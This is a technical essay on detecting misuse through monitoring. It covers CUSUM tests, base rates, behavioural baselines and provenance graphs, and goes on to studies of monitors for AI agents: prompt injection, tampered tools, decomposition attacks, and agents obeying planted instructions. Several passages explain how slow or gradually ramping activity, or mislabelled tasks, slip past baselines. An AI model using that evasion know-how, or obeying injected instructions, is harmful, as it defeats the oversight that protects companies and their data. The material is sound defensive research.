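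Page proposed the CUSUM test in 1954, according to Moustakides's *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*. It has long been useful in quality control for detecting machines that drift slowly out of adjustment. How quickly it detects a change depends on the average score per day after the change. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information each observation carries. If daily counts are normally distributed, it equals the square of the excess divided by twice the variance. With a standard deviation of 100 records, an excess of 100 records a day gives 0.5 and an excess of 10 gives 0.005, so taking a tenth as much each day reduces the evidence per day a hundredfold.

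*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the standard first-order formula:

delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / information per observation.

The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. For an excess of 100 records a day, the formula gives 14 days, during which the clerk takes 1,400 records. For an excess of 10 a day, it gives about 1,400 days and 14,000 records.

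The second result can't be right, because it exceeds the 1,000 days between false alarms. The test would have raised an alert by accident before then. The formula becomes accurate only as the time between false alarms grows without limit, and 1,000 days is not nearly long enough for such a small excess. A better approximation treats the total as if it changed continuously. Let D be the information per day and a the threshold, with a small adjustment because the totals arrive once a day. Then

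time between false alarms ≈ (eᵃ − a − 1) / D,

delay ≈ (a − 1 + e⁻ᵃ) / D.

The first equation gives the value of a that produces one false alarm per 1,000 days, and the second gives the delay. The table compares the results with the first-order formula and with a simpler monitor that checks each day separately. The simpler monitor raises an alert when a day's count exceeds 1,309 records, which also happens by chance once in 1,000 days.

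| Excess per day | Daily limit | CUSUM, first-order formula | CUSUM, better approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 55 days, 5,500 records | 14 days, 1,400 records | 10 days, 1,050 records |
| 50 records | 210 days, 10,400 records | 55 days, 2,800 records | 31 days, 1,550 records |
| 10 records | 720 days, 7,200 records | 1,400 days, 14,000 records | 240 days, 2,400 records |

Adding up the evidence catches all three thefts much sooner than the daily limit does, but the clerk can still take more in total by taking fewer records each day. She gets more than twice as many records at 10 a day as at 100, if she is willing to wait eight months. Below about 10 a day, slowing down further reduces the total she can take before an alert, because an alert that would have occurred by chance anyway cuts the theft short. An investigator might not believe such an alert, however.

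A more sophisticated test would not do better under these assumptions. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the problem as one of deciding when to stop and react. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that he compared tests with the same time between false alarms by their worst-case expected delay, and showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent observations. The clerk who takes 10 records a day is hard to detect because the log contains little evidence, and combining the same daily totals differently cannot add any. A company could get more evidence by also recording which records she reads.

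The assumptions favor the monitor, though. The figures in the last column depend on the company knowing in advance how much a thief would add each day. If it sets the test for an excess of 100 and the clerk takes 10, the expected delay rises from 240 days to about 440, and she gets 4,400 records instead of 2,400. A test set for 10 would take 21 days to notice an excess of 100, twice as long as the right setting. Running several tests at once covers more possibilities but adds false alarms. Real working days are also not independent. A busy Monday makes a busy Tuesday more likely, and a run of busy days looks just like the start of a small theft.

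False alarms also increase with the number of employees. If each person triggers one false alarm per 1,000 days, a company that runs the test on 10,000 people gets ten a day. To reduce that to one a day, the company has to allow each person only one per 10,000 days. The delay in detecting an excess of 100 then rises from 10 days to 15, which is tolerable, but the delay for an excess of 10 rises from 240 days to about 600.

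CUSUM does not account for how likely a theft is beforehand. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes an alternative by Shiryaev that uses the chance that a theft begins on any given day to keep a running probability that one has begun. Each day, it adds that chance to the odds that a theft has begun and multiplies the sum by the day's likelihood ratio. If the clerk reads exactly 1,100 records every day from the start of monitoring, the probability of theft passes one half after 12 days when the daily chance is one in 1,000, and after 17 days when it is one in 10,000.

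Uppuluri and colleagues also update a probability step by step, and one version of their method starts each step from the previous result. If the group's behaviour doesn't become more varied between two steps, their formula reduces the probability of an anomaly to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Shiryaev's formula doesn't have this defect. CUSUM's total can also fall to zero, but the next suspicious day can raise it.

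### Why most alerts are false

When the service account sent the customer file to an outside address, the probability of theft was still only 0.8 per cent, because thefts were so rare. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor, with the base rate as the prior, and recall and the false-positive rate as the two likelihoods. Suppose one trace in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In a million traces, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 106 is correct.

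Most people expect a much higher figure from a monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time on harmless traces. Axelsson calls this mistake the base-rate fallacy and admits the result surprised him too.

When harm is rare, lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than raising recall. Perfect recall would improve the figure from one in 106 to one in 101. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would improve it to about one in 12, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent to almost one in two.

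Axelsson assumed that a small installation with a few dozen computers would produce a million log records and have two intrusions a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, with each intrusion affecting one event. If the monitor flags one harmless event in 100,000, it gives one false alarm a day. Two in three alerts are then real if it catches every intrusion, and 58 per cent are real if it catches 70 per cent of them. If it flags one harmless event in 1,000, it gives 100 false alarms a day and only about 2 per cent of alerts are real. Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

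He concluded that a useful monitor needs a false-positive rate below one in 100,000 events. He says the input figures were his own estimates, but the problem would still be serious if they were wrong by a factor of ten. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

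Few of the detectors other researchers had tested by then came near his requirement. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between one alert in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. Those that used statistics of users' behaviour were among the worst. Some of the best results came from methods that learned sequences of system calls, as Forrest and colleagues had done, and most of the data for these came from programs in live use. The contrast makes sense, because people have no equivalent of the code that fixes most of what a program does.

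Evidence from several sources can overcome a low base rate. An alert from the monitor above multiplies the odds of harm by 95, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. If a second monitor with the same accuracy also flags the trace, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 95 and the probability of harm becomes 47 per cent. But two monitors that watch the same person rarely make independent errors. If the clerk moves to a new department, she will read different records, at different hours and from a different office, and every monitor will detect the change at once.

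A company can also change how much behaviour it judges at a time. If it judges each of 1,000 accounts every day with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it gets ten false alerts a day, compared with ten a month if it judges each account monthly at the same rate. Monthly judging works well for a theft that goes on for weeks, but a theft that takes one night will be hard to see in a month's total, and the alert may come weeks after the theft.

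The remaining choice is what to do with an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring all of them makes the monitor useless. As a compromise, it proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules for when to respond to a signal. Waiting is sensible when a suspect can do little damage in the meantime, as with the payroll clerk, who takes at most 100 records a day. It is riskier with the service account, which can send the whole customer table in a few minutes.

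### How well baselines work on people

People are harder to model than a mail program but have several features that help. Most employees have a routine, as the payroll clerk does. Many share a role with colleagues, who provide a comparison when the whole department has a busy day. An employee who stays for years also builds up a long history. (A later section deals with actors whose normal behaviour is much more varied or changes quickly.)

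One of the most detailed recent tests still found baselines weak when used alone. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company with 200 people, 343 devices and 23 services, which together produced about 415,000 log events a day. He inserted 26 types of attack, including employees abusing emergency access, and people or services copying data. He also added harmless activities that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to a breakdown. The table gives averages over ten simulations. The last column is the most useful to a security team because it shows how many attacks a detector finds when limited to ten false positives a day.

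| Detector | Attacks found at its usual setting | False positives per day at that setting | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event sequences, each event judged by the two before it | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Behaviour baselines for people, devices, services and jobs | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Unusual hourly activity (Isolation Forest) | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Signals combined, with frequent ones given less weight | 62% | 30 | 49% |
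| Signals combined across linked accounts and devices, with tuned rules | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The behaviour baselines flag combinations that have never occurred before, such as a person using a new system, and volumes far from the usual one. Their 317 false positives a day are about one for every 1,300 events, which is a low rate but still a lot for someone to read. The sequence detector builds on the work on system calls, but here it covers people and services as well as programs, and it gives more false alarms than any other detector in the table.

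Canale's detectors learned their baselines of normal behaviour from the first 12 hours of each 36-hour simulation, which is less than one full day and night. A company with a year of logs would probably do better than 7 per cent. On the other hand, the simulated people resembled each other far more than people in the reference data do. Canale reports a Gini coefficient of 0.05 for the simulation and 0.25 to 0.70 for the reference data. The coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone is the same. When he repeated the comparison with more varied people, the ranking of the detectors did not change.

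The large improvement in the last two rows comes from adding up weak signals, as CUSUM does, though by a rougher method. Each person or device has a risk r between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight w changes it to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

The more often a rule fires, the less weight its signals carry. A rule that fires once a day keeps about 91 per cent of its weight, and one that fires 90 times a day keeps 10 per cent. This discount is a crude substitute for a likelihood ratio, since a rule that fires constantly must be firing mostly on harmless behaviour. Four signals of weight 0.3 within an hour bring the risk to 0.76, above the alert threshold of 0.7.

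The same formula would never catch a slow theft, because the risk halves every six hours. If the payroll clerk sets off one signal of weight 0.3 each day, fifteen-sixteenths of the risk has gone by the time the next one arrives. Her risk settles at about 0.31, however long she continues. A longer half-life would let these signals add up, but it would also let harmless ones add up.

The choice of feature also mattered. Until Canale added a separate baseline for each combination of account, table and hour, the detectors missed thefts that appeared only as a large volume of reading in a single log. With the new baselines, he found 29 of 39. Such narrow baselines would expose a thief who copies the customer table through the service account in the afternoon, when the account normally reads nothing, but not one who copies it during the nightly backup.

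Some of the better results also depended on knowing the attacks in advance. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules, and the tuned detectors lost about two-thirds of their recall on new types. Recall within the alert budget also fell by half when the simulated company was ten times as large and the budget stayed at ten alerts a day.

Canale calls his positive results best cases, because every system in the simulation keeps a complete log, and tables link each person to their devices and sessions. Real companies have gaps in both. He therefore also ran the detectors on authentication logs from Los Alamos. These logs cover 58 days and 1.05 billion events, including activity by a red team, people whose job is to imitate attackers. The detectors found red-team activity within the alert budget only once. The logs come from a single source and lack the tables that link accounts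 to people and devices, so missing information, rather than the baselines, may explain much of the failure.

Evidence about insiders is even thinner than evidence about intruders. Canale also used CERT r4.2, a standardised dataset about employees who turn against their company, but those employees are simulated too. A detector that scores well on such data can find the kinds of insider that the simulation's designers imagined. Real insiders may leave traces much closer to those of their honest colleagues, and companies have no record of the insiders they never catch.

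## Baselines when the workload is diverse and changing

A baseline is easy to set for the payroll clerk because she reads about the same number of records every day, and that number hardly changes from year to year. An AI agent's workload may have neither kind of regularity. It can be diverse, meaning that the agent's normal behaviour varies widely at any given time because it does many different jobs. It can also drift, meaning that normal behaviour changes over time, for instance because people find new uses for the agent. Either can happen without the other. An agent that has always handled the same thirty kinds of request has a diverse but stable workload, while the workload of a backup account whose table grows every week drifts but isn't diverse.

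### How much a wide spread hides

Suppose an AI agent takes over the clerk's work and also handles requests from other departments. It still reads an average of 1,000 records a day, but the standard deviation is 400 instead of 100. If a thief uses it to read an extra 100 records a day, the excess is a quarter of a standard deviation, and each daily total provides a sixteenth as much evidence as before. The table shows the effect on the monitors from the previous section, each set to give one false alarm per 1,000 days.

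| Standard deviation | Daily limit | CUSUM, first-order formula | CUSUM, better approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records | 55 days, 5,500 records | 14 days, 1,400 records | 10 days, 1,050 records |
| 400 records | 440 days, 44,000 records | 220 days, 22,000 records | 83 days, 8,300 records |

The first-order formula is again too pessimistic, but even with the better approximation, the thief gets eight times as many records. If he accepts the same risk as before, he can take 400 records a day and expect an alert after about ten days, when he will have about 4,200.

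The company could make the test more sensitive. If it accepted a false alarm every 100 days, the delay would fall from 83 days to about 30. But with 1,000 such agents, it would get ten false alarms a day instead of one.

These figures assume the daily totals follow a normal distribution. The totals for an agent with varied work probably don't, because someone occasionally asks for a full export of the customer table. These exports would keep triggering a daily limit unless the company raised it so high that it missed almost everything else.

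### Going stale or absorbing the theft

When workloads drift, a company must decide how often to update its baselines. Suppose the clerk's employer is growing, so each day she reads one more record than the day before. Her average passes 1,050 after 50 days. If the company never updates her baseline, her daily CUSUM scores are positive on average from then on, and the test raises a false alarm about a month later. False alarms then become more frequent as her reading moves further from the baseline.

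The usual remedy is to relearn the baseline, for example by comparing each day with the average of the previous 30 days. That average lags only about 15 records behind the clerk's growing workload, so her scores stay negative on average and their total keeps falling back towards zero.

A thief can exploit this by taking one extra record on the first day, two on the second and so on. His daily totals then exactly match those of the honest clerk with a growing workload. After 200 days, he is taking 200 extra records a day and has about 20,000 in all. No window or threshold can flag the thief without also flagging the clerk, because the monitor receives the same numbers in both cases.

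Relearning can even hide a theft that starts abruptly. If someone takes 100 extra records every day, the 30-day average rises by about three records a day, and the apparent excess shrinks. Without random variation, the CUSUM total climbs to 4 by the sixteenth day and then falls, never reaching the threshold of about 5. Random variation will sometimes push it over the threshold, but CUSUM with a fixed baseline would detect the same theft in only ten days on average.

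A company can reduce the problem by keeping the old baseline alongside the new one and asking somebody to explain any lasting difference between them. It can also relearn the baseline only when there is a recorded reason, such as a transfer to another department. This is manageable for a payroll office, but if an agent's users bring it new kinds of work every week, somebody would constantly have to explain differences.

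### The case against baselines

Someone might conclude that baselines are useless for AI agents and busy shared accounts. That conclusion depends on four claims.

| Claim | When it would be false |
|---|---|
| A baseline flags only behaviour that is improbable given the actor's past | The monitor also uses a description of what harm would look like |
| In a diverse workload, harmful behaviour is about as probable as harmless behaviour | Some feature, such as where files go, stays narrow whatever the task |
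| In a drifting workload, new harmless behaviour looks as strange as new harmful behaviour | The company hears about changes in advance, or similar actors change in the same way |
| Harm is rare, and reviewers can read only a few false alerts | Other evidence can confirm or dismiss an alert cheaply |

If all four claims are true, the monitor must either miss most of the harm or produce more alerts than anyone can read. The claim that harm is rare is hard to dispute for most companies. The claims about diversity and drift depend on the actor and on what the monitor measures, so they need to be tested.

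### A simulated company under change

In a single-author study, Canale tested several kinds of change in a simulated company that faced many attacks, about 35 a day. With a limit of ten false positives a day, his baselines alone had found 7 per cent of attacks. Combining signals and giving less weight to frequent ones ("rarity-weighted fusion") had found 49 per cent, and this rose to 71 per cent when he also tuned the rules and spread risk across linked accounts and devices. At the same limit, a company with only one attack a month would still have to read about 420 false alerts for each attack found by the best of these methods.

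The table shows how false positives per day changed when Canale altered one condition at a time.

| Change | Baselines alone | Rarity-weighted fusion |
|---|---|---|
| A service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday | 317 → 393 | 30 → 35 |
| Each identifying field missing from 30% of log entries | 318 → 512 | 31 → 38 |
| Ten times as many people and as much traffic | 318 → 2,700 | 31 → 34 |

The launch, the reorganisation and the holiday had little effect, which is evidence against the claim that baselines fail when the workload drifts. Fusion rarely raises an alert over a single unfamiliar action, so most ordinary change stays below its threshold. But the share of attacks it found while raising at most ten false positives a day also fell, from 49 to 44 per cent. The simulations lasted two days at most, long enough to test a few sudden changes but not a workload that keeps changing for months.

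A detector can also stop finding most attacks while its false positives stay level. In another experiment, attackers ran new malicious programs on employees' computers. When the employees installed no other new software, fusion found 70 per cent of these attacks, with 38 false positives a day. When they installed 300 harmless new programs each working day, it still gave about 38 false positives a day but found only 5 per cent of the attacks. New programs had become common, so fusion gave almost no weight to the signal that a program had never run before. Like a relearning baseline, it avoided false positives by discounting the kind of event that the attacks produced.

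The tenfold company shows the same pattern. Fusion's alert volume barely changed, but recall within the budget roughly halved, from 62 to 32 per cent for one version, because each attack was ranked against ten times as much harmless activity.

Canale also made people's activity levels much more unequal, and fusion's recall within the budget fell only from 52 to 49 per cent. This offers limited reassurance about diverse workloads, because the experiment varied people's overall levels of activity and not the range of jobs that one person does. Someone who reads 5,000 records every day has an unusual baseline, but it covers a narrow range of activity.

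Canale also found that fusion performed worse with a longer memory. When an account's risk halved every hour, fusion gave 9.7 false positives a day and found 56 per cent of attacks within the budget. When the risk halved every 24 hours, it gave 120 false positives a day and found 33 per cent. He concludes that slow attacks need a separate detector with a longer horizon, which could be a test such as CUSUM.

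Attackers' methods change too. Canale's complete system, which adds a language model to review the alerts, lost even more recall on attack types written after the tuning. It found 88 per cent of attacks of the older types but only 17 per cent (14 of 81) of the new ones. Part of the drop came from three new types that copy large amounts of data and appear in only one log. The system had no volume baseline for that log and missed all 27 of these attacks. It found 26 per cent of the other 54, so the missing baseline does not explain most of the drop.

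### Real logins, and a second simulation

The baselines did worst on the real login records from Los Alamos. They flagged each new pairing of a user and a computer, which produced 32,000 alerts a day, or about one for every 570 log entries. They caught 37 per cent of the 169 red-team cases, but an analyst would have had to find those among the other alerts. Honest users often log in to unfamiliar computers, so the intruders' logins looked ordinary. Fusion cut the alerts to three a day but found no intruders. The only successful alert within the budget came after Canale added a neural network that predicts which connections are likely. That alert's evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases.

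Baselines did better on the simulated insiders in the CERT data. After 30 days of learning, baselines alone found 53 per cent of the 70 insiders with at most ten false positives a day, slightly more than any fusion method Canale tried on that data. The short learning period in Canale's own simulation may have held the baselines back, though the two simulations differ in many other ways.

### A baseline for each task, or for each group of peers

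A company can divide a diverse workload into narrower ones, each with its own baseline. Suppose an agent spends half of its days processing invoices, reading about 600 records a day, and the other half compiling sales reports, reading about 1,400. The daily count has a standard deviation of 100 within each kind of day, but about 410 across all days. If the monitor can identify the day's task, it can use the baseline for that task and detect an excess of 100 records a day in about ten days, as it did with the clerk.

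Canale had some success with a simple version of this that used the hour of the day as a proxy for the task. At night, backups copied data between the company's sites at about 30 times the daytime rate. Baselines that compared traffic with the usual level for that hour found 7 of the 14 attacks that copied data this way. Baselines that ignored the hour found two, and all ten of their false alerts were backups.

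An AI agent's jobs don't follow a timetable, so the monitor has to learn the task from something else. If it relies on a label that the thief controls, he can call an invoice day a report day and read 800 extra records without leaving the baseline. (A later section discusses tasks that somebody records in advance.)

Each task also needs its own history. An agent that does 50 equally common jobs, one a day, does each about five times in a working year. With only five observations, the true standard deviation could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated one. Canale's hourly baselines required at least five earlier values. If an account had fewer for a given table and hour, the program compared it with its other hours, then with its use of other tables, and finally with other accounts that read the same table.

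Comparing an agent with its peers works when their workloads rise and fall for the same reasons. Suppose ten agents do the same job for ten offices, and 90 per cent of the variance in each agent's daily total comes from causes they share, such as the end of the month. Subtracting the other nine agents' average from each agent's total reduces the standard deviation from 400 records to about 130, so the test detects an excess of 100 records a day in 17 days instead of 83. If each agent's workload depends only on what its own office asks for, the subtraction adds noise and slows detection slightly.

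Comparing an agent with its peers also helps with drift that affects all of them, but for the same reason it can't reveal harm common to the whole group. If every agent receives a tampered tool in the same update, each will still look like the rest. Canale did not test comparisons with a person's team or role, and lists this as a gap in his study.

### Features that stay the same across tasks

The number of records read is a poor feature for an agent with many jobs because it varies widely between them, but other features may vary much less. Whether the agent is processing invoices or compiling reports, it has little reason to change an audit log, read another program's passwords or send files to an address nobody at the company has used. A baseline of what the agent accesses and where it sends files can therefore be useful even when a baseline of volume isn't.

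Such features work best when a program's code limits what it can do. In Canale's simulation, baselines caught every attack in which one service called a function of another service for the first time. A service normally calls only the functions its code mentions, so a new call stands out. An agent that writes and runs its own programs has no fixed list of calls.

Features can also seem more stable than they are. When new software made unfamiliar programs too common to be suspicious, Canale added a classifier that examined the contents of each program's file. With 3,000 harmless new programs arriving each working day, it found 95 per cent of the attacks, with 5.3 false positives a day. He then repeated the test with harmless software made with build tools absent from the classifier's training. It found 98 per cent of the attacks but gave 539 false positives a day, because it had partly learned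 to recognise the familiar build tools and mistook harmless software made with other tools for malicious software.

### Agents that exist for one job

An agent that starts up for one job and then disappears has no history of its own. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic without knowing which agent caused it.

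The obvious solution is to link the agent's actions to the person or service that started it. Canale tested the value of a similar link by removing the table that records who owns each device. False positives from fusion rose from 31 to 51 a day, because a person and her laptop now counted as two suspects, each with half the evidence.

A company can reliably link events to agent sessions by running each session in its own container, an isolated environment whose processes the company can track from start to finish. King, Zhang and colleagues recorded agents this way in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). They checked 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found none of the 8,240 events in the wrong session's log. Their method doesn't cover agents that run on shared machines without a container, agents that were already running when logging began, or agents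 built into desktop applications.

Even a perfect link between an agent and the person who assigned its task may not produce a useful baseline. Pogorelec points out that the agent may enter a system the person doesn't use directly, which would look new in her history even if the agent were doing exactly what she wanted. Someone who starts twenty agents a day for twenty different jobs also has a diverse workload herself.

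### Are service accounts more regular than people?

Many service accounts do the same job at the same time every day, so baselines should suit them better than they suit people. In a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, about 72 per cent of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts and credentials used by software, including AI agents) than from people. But only about half reported baselines for service accounts, and about half for AI agents, compared with 76.2 per cent for people's sign-ins, according to Pogorelec. The respondents' confidence may therefore come from something other than baselines, such as rules about what each account may do.

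Canale's baselines found 38 per cent of attacks involving non-human identities, compared with 57 per cent of attacks involving people. The services were regular enough for baselines to work, but the system had no baseline for volume, and three of the eight attack types in this group were large copies. If the eight types were equally common, the baselines found about 60 per cent of the other attacks, roughly the same as for people. The baselines he added later caught most of the large copies without adding false positives.

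A company may also not know which of its accounts behave regularly. Accounts listed as users in the Los Alamos logs were about 68 per cent as active at weekends as on weekdays, which Canale attributes to automated programs running under those accounts. Conversely, a service account can become less regular when a company gives it to an AI agent. It is still labelled a service account, but its behaviour now depends on what people ask the agent to do.

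### Detectors built on records of system activity

Some detectors build a provenance graph from more detailed records of what happens inside a computer. The graph shows which processes started others, which files each process read or wrote, and where it connected. This can reveal that a file reached the network through three programs, even if each program did something ordinary.

Yan, An and colleagues (2026), in *ProvAgent*, argue that earlier detectors of this kind often mistake legitimate variation for an attack, partly because they compare each process with processes in general. Their system compares it with processes of the same name. It learns to represent each process as a point, so that processes with the same name lie close together. For each name c, it finds the centre μ of the harmless examples and the smallest radius R that encloses nearly all of them. A new process named c at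 point z is suspicious if

distance from z to μ > R,

or if z lies closer to the centre for some other name. For example, a process that calls itself nginx, a web server, but behaves like find, a tool that searches for files, would be suspicious. The system treats files and network connections in the same way, using file names and port numbers.

The researchers compared the system with six earlier ones on logs from two exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a red team attacked computers that were also doing ordinary work. The table gives the results for one set of logs, called THEIA, from each exercise. A node is a process, file or network connection.

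| System | Attack nodes found, exercise 3 (of 118) | Harmless nodes flagged (of 699,177) | Attack nodes found, exercise 5 (of 69) | Harmless nodes flagged (of 747,383) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProvAgent | 71 | 6,574 | 20 | 3,131 |
| OCR-APT | 39 | 121,339 | 57 | 127,948 |
| Flash | 22 | 32,082 | 43 | 295,729 |
| MAGIC | 115 | 394,906 | 1 | 296,554 |
| ThreaTrace | 88 | 671,883 | 66 | 739,322 |
| Orthrus | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
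| Kairos | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

ProvAgent has the best balance, but in exercise 3 it still flagged about 93 harmless nodes for every attack node. Several nodes can belong to one incident, so this ratio doesn't translate directly into alerts a day. Most of its false positives came from confusing programs that make similar system calls, such as mv, which moves files, and sleep, which waits for a set time. The figures here cover only ProvAgent's first stage, which passes its alerts to a group of language models for further investigation.

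The results for the earlier systems need some caution. Yan and colleagues ran those systems themselves, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival system carefully than their own. ThreaTrace, which flagged 96 per cent of harmless nodes in exercise 3, may have been badly set up for these logs. The paper's tables also contain apparent errors, such as identical figures for two systems on one computer. The comparison did not isolate the effect of benign change, for example by running the same detector before and after a reorganisation.

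Canale tested his own general-purpose detectors on another set of logs from exercise 3, covering 11 days and 41 million events. The version of fusion that spreads risk across a graph found all three attacks he could score, with 109 false positives a day. Simple novelty baselines also found all three, but with 51,000 false positives a day. No detector found any of the attacks with ten or fewer false positives a day. He did not run the specialised systems, so his figures can't confirm or contradict those of Yan and colleagues.

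Comparing processes by name is a form of peer grouping. It works well for a web server, which does much the same thing on every computer. But an AI agent's process has the same name whether it is fixing a bug or preparing a sales report. The radius for that name would have to be large enough to include both jobs, so it might also include a theft.

### What tests on AI agents have found

Security vendors argue that behavioural monitoring can catch misuse that permission checks miss, because an intruder with valid credentials may still behave differently from the account's usual user. In Abnormal AI's survey, 43 per cent of respondents named AI agents as the area of behavioural monitoring where their organisations would invest most over the next two years. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in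 five said they were very or extremely effective. These are self-assessments collected by a company with a product to sell, and the split may reflect that some respondents' agents have much narrower jobs than others'.

King and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code. In some sessions, the agent used a tool the researchers had tampered with, or read a file or web page containing hidden instructions. In others, the user asked for something harmful under a harmless pretext. Each recording combined the session's text, including the descriptions of the available tools, with a log of about 3,500 system calls and related events.

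The median harmless session matched the median malicious one even on the system-call log features that best separated the two groups. The groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of values. We would expect this from a diverse workload, because ordinary coding also involves starting programs, searching folders and contacting outside addresses, so a typical attack lies well within the normal range.

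The researchers measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The default rules of Falco, an open-source monitor designed for servers, scored only about 0.57. The best detector, a small language model trained on labelled sessions, used only system calls and scored 0.92 on attack families absent from its training data. A more conventional classifier scored 0.75 with system calls alone and 0.85 when it also had data on the session's text and tools.

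These results show that system calls contain useful evidence about agents, but none of them comes from a baseline. The trained detectors learned from examples of attacks, whereas a baseline learns only from past behaviour. AUROC also averages over every threshold, including many that would produce far too many alerts. In an extreme case, Canale found that a classifier of program files had an AUROC of 0.958 when tested with harmless files from unfamiliar build tools, but caught no malware when its false-positive rate was limited to 1 per cent.

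The best source of evidence depended on the attack. When a tampered tool secretly copied passwords into a log file, detectors that used system calls averaged 0.98 and those that used the text and tool descriptions averaged 0.59, because the copying never appeared in the text. When the agent retrieved documents containing misleading references, the system-call detectors averaged 0.70 and the text-based detectors 0.91. A baseline built on one kind of log would therefore miss some attacks even if the agent's workload never changed.

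King and colleagues also took detectors trained on Claude Code and tested them on 592 sessions of an agent built on a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, with different surrounding software. Three of the four detectors still scored between 0.84 and 0.998. The fourth scored 0.66, and the researchers traced its failure to one feature, the number of different temporary files. Claude Code creates temporary files in every session, but the other agent created none in 57 per cent of its sessions because its software kept tool results in memory. A routine software update could probably cause the same failure, even if the agent's workload stayed the same.

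## Language models that read the whole trace

One of the detectors trained on Claude Code failed on another agent because it had learned to count temporary files, which have little to do with harm. A language model can instead read the messages and commands in the trace. Its training text included many accounts of backups, migrations and thefts, so a company can show it a newly deployed agent's trace and ask whether the actions look harmful, without first collecting months of the agent's logs or listing every goal the agent might have.

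A language model that reads the whole trace could avoid the main weakness of baselines on varied workloads, which is that they rate an agent's first migration as just as unusual as its first theft. The model can also assess what the actions would accomplish. If the messages discuss a move to a new cloud provider, sending the customer file to that provider makes sense, but sending it to a free file-sharing site doesn't.

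General knowledge can also mislead a monitor. It apparently misled GPT-4o in the goal-recognition tests, where the model relied on what usually happens instead of on what the actor had done.

### What the monitor sees and what it scores

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by three researchers at Oxford, defines a monitor by three choices: which part of the trace it sees, after which messages it gives a score, and how it arrives at the score. Most of the monitors in the benchmark rate suspicion from 1 to 10. If σₜ is the score at message t and θ is the threshold, the monitor raises its alert at

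t* = min{t : σₜ ≥ θ},

the first message whose score reaches the threshold.

| Design | What the monitor sees | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | The agent's latest message | The action in that message |
| Whole history | Every message so far from the user, the agent and its tools | The intent behind all the tasks together |
| Latest action in context | Every message so far | Only the agent's latest action |
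| Extract, then score | At least five quotations that an earlier model call picked from the history, plus the user's first message | How suspicious the agent looks |
| Layered summaries | Summaries of separate interactions | The pattern across them |

Suppose a user tries to steal customer records by giving an agent four requests: read the table, compress it, store the file and upload it to an outside address. A monitor that sees one message at a time has to score the upload with no information about what the file contains. Both designs that see the whole history can connect the upload to the customer table, but their scores should differ if the agent declines to upload the file. The monitor that scores intent should still give a high suspicion score, because the user's plan is as harmful as before, while the one that scores the latest action should give a low score.

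Extracting evidence first keeps hundreds of routine messages out of the final judgement. The Oxford researchers adapted this design from Arike and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors often do better when given less information. But the scoring step can't recover anything the extraction step left out. Layered summaries have the same weakness, but they can cover far more activity than a model could read at once.

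### From judging requests to judging actions

An earlier paper, *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), tested monitors that reread the growing list of requests whenever a new one arrived. Chen and colleagues rewrote harmful agent tasks as series of harmless-looking requests, which people then checked. As the Oxford researchers describe the results, monitors did better when they could see earlier requests, and inexpensive models came close to ideal performance. Mixing in random harmless requests made the harm harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues counted any flag up to the request that completed the harmful goal as a success, so a monitor that flagged the first request got full credit.

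The Oxford benchmark builds on their data and has about 6,200 traces. The decomposition traces consist of 582 harmful series of requests, 583 harmless ones, and another 582 harmful series with harmless requests mixed in. The agent eventually refuses in a further 1,644 traces. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of these and ignores it in 947. One model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote all the new agent messages and made up the tools' replies.

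The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Three used guard models and 14 used prompts, nine of which came from Chen and colleagues. Each configuration could flag at most 10 per cent of the harmless traces. The table shows four of these configurations with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the same measure as AUROC in the previous section, and guessing gives 0.5. A trace's score here is the highest score among its messages.

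| Design | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: recall | Injection: AUC | Injection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Whole history | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Latest action in context | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Extract, then score | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

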